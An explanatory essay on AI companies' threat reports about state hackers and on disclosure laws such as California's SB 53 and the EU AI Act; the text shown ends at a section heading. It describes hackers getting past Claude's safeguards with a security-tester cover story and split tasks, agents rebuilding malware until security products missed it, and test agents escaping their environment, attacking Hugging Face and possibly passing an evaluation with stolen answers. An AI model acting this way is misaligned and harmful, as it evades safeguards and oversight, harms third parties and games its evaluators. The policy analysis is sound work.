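# Should AI companies be required to publicly disclose misuse of their models by state hackers?

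## What do AI companies disclose about state hackers today?

State hackers are people who break into computer systems for a government, as employees, contractors or members of a group it sponsors. Since February 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published accounts of hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who used commercial AI models. These accounts, usually called threat reports, describe misuse of a company's products that the company has found and stopped. California and the European Union now require AI developers to tell officials about certain serious incidents, but threat reports are voluntary. Each company chooses which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail.

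Proposals to require disclosure raise two separate questions: whether a company must report misuse by state hackers at all, and whether the report goes to the public or only to a government body that keeps it confidential. If only the government body receives it, the public may learn nothing even when reporting is mandatory.

The argument for requiring disclosure starts from the fact that AI companies can see misuse that victims and, ordinarily, governments cannot. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are hosted models, which run on the servers of their provider or a cloud company, and the operator can see how customers use them. Someone who receives a phishing email, a message written to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, sees only the finished text. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which the company's investigators could see hackers asking ChatGPT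 for such emails, adjusting the tone, and working on the code of their malicious software in other sessions.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. Google has tracked a China-linked group it calls UNC6508, which targets American academic, medical and military research institutions. The group ran an open model inside cloud systems it had broken into, which left fewer records than a commercial service would have kept, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off*. A disclosure rule based on AI companies' own logs would miss this kind of activity.

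### The first disclosure, February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published companion posts, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. The leads came from Microsoft, which at the time tracked more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them state actors. Its analysts gave OpenAI data on activity from servers and other infrastructure that they already associated with particular groups, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. The posts named five groups, using Microsoft's code names.

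| Group | Government tie | What the group used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on defence and on North Korea; drafting phishing content; reading up on publicly known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (probably the Revolutionary Guard) | Drafting phishing emails; help with code; research on how malicious software avoids detection |
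| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; content for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; research on intelligence agencies; fixing code |

Much of this activity resembles how office workers use chatbots. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

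Neither company thought that the hackers had gained much. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI already provided, which matched earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models and no particularly novel techniques, but it published anyway to expose early moves by well-known groups and help other defenders. That is a low bar for publication, which is relevant to deciding how serious misuse should be before disclosure is required.

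### How a company makes a threat report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes its work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. The other companies describe much the same work, and the cases OpenAI published in October 2025 show what it involves.

AI companies can detect misuse themselves or learn of it from others. Anthropic relies on automated tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Misuse is hard to detect because most of what hackers ask for looks innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could belong to ordinary work or to an attack. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour across an account or a cluster of accounts. Each company decides how much to spend on detection and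 how suspicious a pattern must look before it opens a case.

Investigators then reconstruct what the users were doing, but they see little beyond the conversations on their own platform. The hackers in the phishing case had also looked into automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not confirm whether they did so or which model they finally used.

Attribution is the judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, that a particular group or government is behind an operation. In the phishing case, the evidence was fairly good. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also sent phishing messages, according to outside reporting. The activity overlapped with that of groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described, and the targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and critics of the Chinese Communist Party.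 OpenAI wrote that the operation had the hallmarks of work done to meet Chinese intelligence requirements, but did not name an agency.

OpenAI was more cautious about a second cluster of accounts. The users wrote in Korean, were active at hours that fit East Asian time zones, and behaved in ways that overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomats. OpenAI wrote that this was consistent with North Korean hackers, but that it could not make the attribution independently. Another company might have attributed the same activity to North Korea, because AI companies are not bound by a common standard of proof.

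Companies next ban the accounts involved, which is probably the step they hesitate over least. OpenAI disabled the accounts in all three hacking cases in its October 2025 report. Companies also use what they have learned to update their safeguards.

When companies share information privately, they usually share indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, that others can search for in their own systems. OpenAI gave such indicators to partners in each of the three cases. Microsoft has committed to promptly notifying another AI provider when it detects a hacking group using that provider's service. Anthropic shares findings with governments, intelligence partners and the public "when relevant".

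The companies have kept the most freedom over the last step, publication. In 2024 OpenAI promised to inform the public about state-affiliated misuse "when warranted", and Microsoft promised to do so "as appropriate". Microsoft described the groups it profiled as a sample, chosen because they best illustrated techniques that the industry needed to track. That is a reasonable way to choose cases for a threat report, but readers cannot infer the full extent of misuse from them.

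Publication has practical uses that private sharing may not. In 2025, Anthropic exposed a propaganda operation that OpenAI then recognised as the work of an actor it had banned the year before. OpenAI credited the detail in Anthropic's public report for the match.

### How the four companies differ

| Company | Frequency | Number of cases | Technical detail | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
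| OpenAI | About every four months from 2024; more often since August 2026 | Over 40 networks from February 2024 to October 2025, including scams and propaganda | Types of request, sorted by category; indicators in hacking cases go to partners | Mainly its own |
| Google | First report in January 2025; roughly quarterly in 2026 | At least four state-linked actors in September 2026 | Names of malicious programs and tools; evidence from break-ins | Gemini and other companies' tools |
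| Anthropic | "Regular", with no stated interval | No running total on its threat intelligence page | Methods that the attackers used | Claude |
| Microsoft | February 2024 and March 2026, besides wider security reports | Five groups in February 2024 | Nine categories of technique in the 2024 post | Models used by groups it tracks; in 2024, OpenAI's |

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, but that figure covers every kind of abuse. The October report contains seven case studies, and only three concern hacking: one on Russian-speaking criminals, one on the Korean-language accounts that OpenAI declined to attribute, and one on the China-linked phishing. Virtualization Review's *Malware, Scams, Influence Ops* (2025) counts ten case studies in an earlier report, from June 2025, which also mixed hacking with scams and propaganda. The number of state hacking groups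 must therefore be much smaller than 40.

In 2026 OpenAI's reports shifted further towards fraud and propaganda. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered scams and four covert propaganda operations. The case closest to espionage involved a set of accounts, probably in China, whose users asked about American citizens and the locations of federal buildings and drafted deceptive emails. The report also has a chapter on China's "cyber special operations", a phrase that refers to propaganda and the harassment of dissidents rather than hacking. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese propaganda campaigns, about data centres and about tariffs.

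In August, OpenAI published a report on a scam network in Cambodia (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*) and another on Russian propaganda (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Its October report covered Russian and Iranian propaganda (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Outsiders can't tell from the reports whether OpenAI caught fewer state hackers in 2026 or preferred to publish on other subjects.

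Google's reporting is the broadest. The series goes back to January 2025, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that studies hackers, writes the reports and also draws on Mandiant, the Google unit that investigates break-ins at other organisations. The group can therefore examine an attack from the victim's side as well as from Gemini's logs. The September 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* and the November edition both cover misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

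The state-linked cases in the September report vary a good deal in seriousness. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) lists two China-linked groups that were trying to automate parts of an intrusion. A Russia-based group experimented with AI models in bots that searched Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. Iranian operators used AI to invent personas and draft political narratives. Google disabled accounts and other assets tied to several of the campaigns it described.

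Anthropic publishes information about misuse of Claude, including individual cases such as those of November 2025 and September 2026. As a security company, Microsoft tracks hacking groups and notes the tools they use. Its 2025 Digital Defense Report examined how AI is changing cybersecurity (Microsoft, 2025), and in March 2026 the company published research on how attackers use AI.

OpenAI's three hacking case studies from October 2025 describe what the hackers asked for and sort the requests into categories adapted from Microsoft's 2024 list. They leave out server addresses and file fingerprints because OpenAI sent those indicators to partners. A hospital or small firm that isn't a partner would learn what such hackers do, but would get little help finding out whether they had been in its own systems.

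### From scripts to agents

The misuse companies report has changed greatly but unevenly since 2024. As late as October 2025, OpenAI found "no evidence of new tactics" in its hacking cases. The groups were adding AI to their existing routines and gained mostly speed and better language.

By contrast, Google the following month described a malicious program that called on an AI model while running, and found that hackers sponsored by North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at all stages of their operations, from researching targets to stealing data. That same month, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state group had Claude carry out much of the work.

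Claude was acting there as an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In February 2026 Google still described hackers as "beginning to show interest" in building their own agents. By May Google had seen groups linked to China and North Korea using AI to look for exploitable software flaws. The September report included a criminal operation in which agents planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

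State-linked groups were less advanced in that report. One China-linked group had used Gemini to design a tool that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself, but the group had only got as far as trying to build it (Riley, 2026, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*). Google had not yet seen any fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

Ten weeks later, the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first attack that AI ran from end to end. The AI studied newly published security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked, with no human directing any stage. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

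The published evidence doesn't show that this was state hacking. Google based its attribution on Russian-language comments in the code and named no group or government. The November report's example of state-linked activity is a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. In Google's reports, then, criminals and unidentified hackers have used autonomous agents before governments have. One possible reason is that the new tools are fast but, as Otto notes, leave conspicuous traces, which matter less to a thief who will be gone in six hours than to a spy who hopes to stay for years. Another is that state hackers run quieter versions on models whose operators cannot see them.

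## How complete and reliable are the voluntary reports?

Security researchers argued for weeks over Anthropic's threat report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, and most of their objections apply to other companies' reports too. The report describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September, used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

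The hackers had built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave these to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack.

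Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

In its announcement of the report, Anthropic first put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second. It later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report has the lower rate. The correction is small, but it concerns the AI's speed and autonomy, which critics doubted most.

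### No indicators of compromise

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack quoted a consultant, Kostas T, who rated Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value", and a security specialist known as djnn, who objected that readers could verify very little of it. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without such details, other organisations could not work out whether the same hackers had attacked them.

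The critics are right that Anthropic listed no server addresses or file fingerprints and did not name the hacking tools the group used. It did notify authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate".

Anthropic has a partial defence, because the group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so file fingerprints might have set off a lot of false alarms. But server addresses would still have been useful. A report on AI misuse can include indicators, as the security firm Volexity showed in October 2025 when it published them for a China-linked group that it believed was using AI models.

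Seven months later, an Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gave some detail. It reported that GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and used 30 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. Defenders can learn from these details how the group worked, but can't search a server's records for them.

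### No published basis for the attribution

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report gives no reasons for that judgement. Anthropic did not mention the hackers' language, their working hours, their account details or any overlap with groups that other companies track. OpenAI had offered that kind of evidence for its own cases a month earlier. The targets would interest Chinese intelligence, but also other governments. Anthropic also saw signs that the hackers passed their access on to other teams, which suggests a large organisation but doesn't show whose it was.

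OpenAI and Google have both described China-linked groups using their models, and a hacker has every reason to pick whichever tool works best. This makes The Grugq's objection to the attribution weak. The well-known security researcher asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI, The Stack reported.

Readers have only Anthropic's word for the attribution, and without a common standard of proof they can't compare its "high confidence" with another company's. The attribution may well be correct, and Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold its evidence, since publishing it could show the hackers how the company identified them.

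### How much the AI did

heise quoted two critics of the report. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that hackers could get models to do what nobody else could. He asked why attackers got 90 percent of what they wanted while everyone else got flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

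Anthropic's main evidence was that Claude made requests faster than a person could and took in far more data than it wrote out. The second pattern suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a user. Both patterns point to heavy automation, but neither shows that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic did not explain whether it was counting commands, hours or something else. If it counted commands, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an ordinary scanning program can also send thousands of requests by itself. The people did a small share of the work, but that share included building the framework and choosing whom to attack.

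Anthropic's own report offers a fairly good answer to Tentler's question. Claude often exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. Most of the roughly 30 targets apparently were not breached. Anthropic's claim was that AI carried out most of the steps, which could be true even if it did many of them badly. That claim is also easier to believe now than in 2025, because Google has described an attack that AI ran from start to finish.

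LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives, but a company can report accurately for selfish reasons. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the argument because it had released open-weight models.

Other experts took the report seriously. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argued that security teams who dismiss such reports as hype create blind spots for themselves, because only AI providers can see this activity. Forrester also thought it unreasonable to expect AI companies to write like the best security firms. Murray, despite his criticisms, called the report a timely reminder to invest in security.

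### A better documented case

Anthropic gave much more detail the following year. The longest hacking case in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a Russian espionage operation that the company calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to redirect guests' traffic and try to infect their phones and laptops.

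| | GTG-1002 (November 2025) | GTG-20006 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None | A section of indicators, and the names of seven malicious tools |
| Basis for attribution | None given | A Russian-speaking operator and his online handle; methods and targets; a fit with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard |
| Evidence from other companies | None cited | A Microsoft report of July 2026 on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks |
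| Evidence of AI's role | Request rates, data volumes and an overall percentage | A description of what AI did at each stage |

This answers the complaint about indicators and largely answers the one about attribution, because outsiders can check Anthropic's account against what others have published. Anthropic was careful to call its attribution "consistent with" reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, which is a weaker claim than an independent finding. The account of what Claude did still relies on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic cites Microsoft's report for the method of theft and infection, not for AI's role.

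The case also shows why indicators may become less useful. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the software until the product no longer detected it. A file fingerprint published months later may therefore not match anything the group still uses.

Attribution may be getting harder too. Anthropic wrote in a report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an example from that report. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university had Claude search for software flaws around the clock, and in a month one of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). Investigators might once have taken work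 of that quality for a government's. A disclosure rule limited to state hackers would depend on judging whether a state is behind an operation, which companies now find more difficult.

### Which cases companies choose

A well-documented case may still be rare. Anthropic said its September report covered the most notable and novel cases it had identified, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". Microsoft did not choose its 2024 cases to be representative either.

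In a wider study by Anthropic, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's requests to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

Most of the misuse Guru and colleagues found was preparation. Sixty-nine percent of the accounts used Claude to develop hacking tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase.

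The researchers selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail to classify them. They anonymised the data and sorted it by technique and risk. The total is not a count of state hackers, or even of all the hackers Anthropic caught. It also counts accounts rather than groups. Anthropic banned more than one account in the GTG-1002 case, so a single government operation could add several accounts to the total where a lone criminal would add only one.

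Totals for all banned accounts are even less informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (July 2025) listed the figures on Anthropic's transparency page, which include appeals, requests from law enforcement, and accounts banned for breaking any of its usage rules. Total bans could rise because of more misuse, more customers or stricter enforcement.

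No total can include hackers whom the company failed to notice. GTG-1002 escaped detection for a while because its requests looked like security testing, but the sustained scale of the attack eventually exposed it. A state group that used Claude sparingly and patiently might never appear in the figures. The study still provides a minimum for detected misuse and a useful picture of what it consists of.

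Many companies publish far less than Anthropic. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) checked whether thirty AI companies in the two countries publish detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or consumers. Sixty percent of the American firms and none of the Chinese firms did.

That test is broader than misuse by state hackers, so the share of American firms that report on hackers is probably below 60 percent. The think tank also campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so it has a reason to welcome the contrast. Even so, the finding suggests a gap in the voluntary reports. If hackers move from an American model to a Chinese one, as the group in OpenAI's phishing case had considered doing, the Chinese company is unlikely to publish anything about them.

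### How long publication takes

Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the group. It spent the first ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims, then published about seven weeks later. The attacks began before Anthropic detected them, so the delay between their start and the report was longer than two months.

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It came out within a few weeks of the latest disruptions but about nine months after the earliest. Collecting cases into one large report makes trends easier to see, but it delays disclosure of the oldest ones. Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July.

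The delay does little harm to organisations that a company warns privately. It matters more to everyone else, especially when the useful information is a server address that the hackers may soon abandon.

### What companies gain and lose by publishing

Companies have commercial reasons to publish. Forrester, which defended the reports, also called them marketing because they show customers that the company detected an attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards. Distrust holds back sales of AI to businesses, and openness helps to reduce it. A record of voluntary reporting also lets a company argue that it can regulate itself.

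Companies also have reasons to stay silent. With every threat report, a company admits that hackers got some use out of its product, and in the GTG-1002 case they got past Claude's safeguards with a simple cover story. A report also reminds customers that the company can examine their conversations. Forrester observed that security firms reveal their own breaches only when forced to, which suggests that the fear of embarrassment is usually strong.

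These incentives favour publishing cases in which the company caught and stopped the hackers over cases it discovered late or learned of from a victim. In its September report, Anthropic also said it had found no hackers using its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which is good for sales. That finding may be accurate, but it doesn't rule out misuse the company failed to detect.

Publication can also damage rivals. In the same report, Anthropic accused seven competing Chinese AI labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation, which here means training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Earlier that week, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also accused Chinese AI companies of systematically doing this to American models, according to CyberScoop.

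OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese propaganda is a harder case because the company was reporting on an attack on its own business interests. One set of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, had produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and it described their construction as "a foundation of US technological leadership". Another set of accounts criticised American tariffs and had links to a network that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data.

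OpenAI reported that the data-centre campaign achieved almost nothing, with "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own accounts. It said it published the case because the operation showed Chinese propagandists testing arguments against AI infrastructure. The case would have ranked low if OpenAI had chosen cases by the harm they did.

OpenAI acknowledged, however, that the campaign lacked impact and had exploited concerns Americans already held. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI invented or exaggerated the facts. Self-interest more probably affected its choice of subject and framing. A hurried reader could conclude that China created the opposition to data centres, which OpenAI did not claim.

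### A comparison with what a company knew

Outsiders can seldom compare what an AI company publishes with what it knows. A California lawsuit has produced one such comparison, although the case concerns accidents rather than hackers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack.

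According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents; Focal News puts the number at 28. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

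OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

If the state's figures are right, the public heard about roughly a third of the incidents. Many of the others may have been minor, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the serious ones. The same fraction also can't be applied to state hackers, because exposing them embarrasses a company less than revealing its own mistakes. But OpenAI had no settled rule for which accidents to disclose. After journalists exposed a separate incident, in which its agents had written to several websites, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for when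 and how it shares such events (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

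## What do current laws require companies to report?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written reporting rules for AI developers, mainly to address disasters and uncontrollable models. Under the three state laws, a company that catches state hackers using its model for espionage would ordinarily have no duty to tell anyone. Under the EU's rules, it may have to tell the European Commission. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules would require it to tell the public.

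### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
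2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the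 control of its developer or user.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to name the attackers or include indicators of compromise, so even when an attack by state hackers must be reported, the report could give officials little that would help other victims.

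The public can't obtain these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Legislators reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office and the state attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If few events meet the definition, the first summary could contain very little.

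California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state some power over what companies publish voluntarily. However, a threat report on ordinary espionage would rarely discuss catastrophic risk.

### Would GTG-1002 have counted?

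SB 53 was not yet in force when GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage in September 2025. If a group did the same today, Anthropic could quickly rule out three of the four kinds of incident the law covers. The hackers worked through user accounts and did not need Claude's weights. Nobody died or was injured because Anthropic lost control of its model. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but in this case the hackers deceived Claude. Claude exaggerated its findings to the hackers, but this did not subvert Anthropic's monitoring.

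The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack can qualify only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and they could have stopped the attack at each review. That looks a lot like oversight, although one could argue that a review of two to ten minutes, after hours of work by Claude, was too brief to be meaningful.

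This condition makes sense in a law about AI that acts alone. But it also means that the more closely a spy agency supervises the AI it uses, the less likely the developer is to have to report the attack.

Anthropic might instead have to consider whether Claude evaded its control, since Claude did things the company forbids. That reading seems strained, because Claude was following the instructions of users who had bypassed the safeguards.

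Even if the attack met the condition on oversight, it almost certainly didn't cause enough damage to qualify. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and confirmed only a handful of intrusions. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen designs or trade secrets might qualify. But spies usually copy files rather than remove them, and it isn't obvious that the owner has then lost any property. The AI company would also have to estimate the damage from a single incident at more than $1 billion, without counting a fall in the victim's share price, because the law excludes lost equity value. It would struggle to make that estimate if it could see the hackers' conversations but not the victim's financial records.

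The fully automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 comes closer to meeting the definition because no human directed any stage of it, but it would still have had to cause enormous damage to qualify. The definition could cover sabotage in which a government's AI shut down a power grid by itself and killed dozens of people, but officials would know that something had happened without a report from an AI company.

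### How narrow the definition is

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, for the Institute for Law and AI) applies the same definition to the attack on Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping a test environment. This case suits the law far better than GTG-1002 does, because the models attacked another company without being told to and OpenAI was running them itself. Even so, the paper concludes that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report the attack.

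They set aside three of the four kinds of incident because those require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. They then examined each element of the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its evaluation with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every means available to finish the task. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

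The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far less than the mass casualties or vast damage described in the statute. Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether each element was met, but they did not rule out a duty to report because few facts were public in July.

Their main objection is that a company must settle these questions before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help settle them. The objection is at least as strong for state hackers, because a company that first notices a suspicious account seldom knows which organisations the hackers have entered or what they took. If the duty to report depends on the final damage, it may begin only after the hackers have left.

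### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. GTG-1002 would fall outside those laws for the same reasons.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a stricter deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline helps officials respond to incidents that qualify for reporting, but companies still don't have to report espionage that doesn't qualify. Illinois, like New York, relies on reports to state officials.

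### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

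Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is much wider than the American one. One death is enough, there is no billion-dollar threshold, and the definition applies however closely people supervised the model. It is less clear whether espionage is covered. State hackers steal mailboxes full of personal data, and the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, so a provider might have to report the theft on that ground. The provider could reply that the theft, though illegal, was not caused by a malfunction of its system.

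The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is clearer about reporting. Companies sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, but Meta refused. Commitment 9 sets deadlines for signatories' first report on a serious incident, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
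|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Under the Code, a "serious cybersecurity breach" should include a break-in at a bank that hackers carried out with Claude, as well as a breach of the model itself, such as the theft of its weights. The Code mentions both cyberattacks and the copying of weights, and its test is whether the model's involvement led to the breach.

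On that reading, Anthropic would probably have to report an attack like GTG-1002 within five days of learning that Claude was involved, if the intrusions were serious. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the group, though it had notified authorities earlier. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the Code explains the Act and cannot add to it, so a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the Act's four results. Meta could make that argument more easily because it did not sign the Code.

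After the first report, signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the harm, the victims, and the chain of events, which is considerably more than California requires.

The public doesn't routinely see any of this. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential what they learn in applying the Act, including trade secrets and security-related information. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets these bodies share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, so the US government could receive a report on state hackers that a hospital in Lyon never sees. The company can still publish its own account.

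The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from providers and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Federal plans and guidance in the United States

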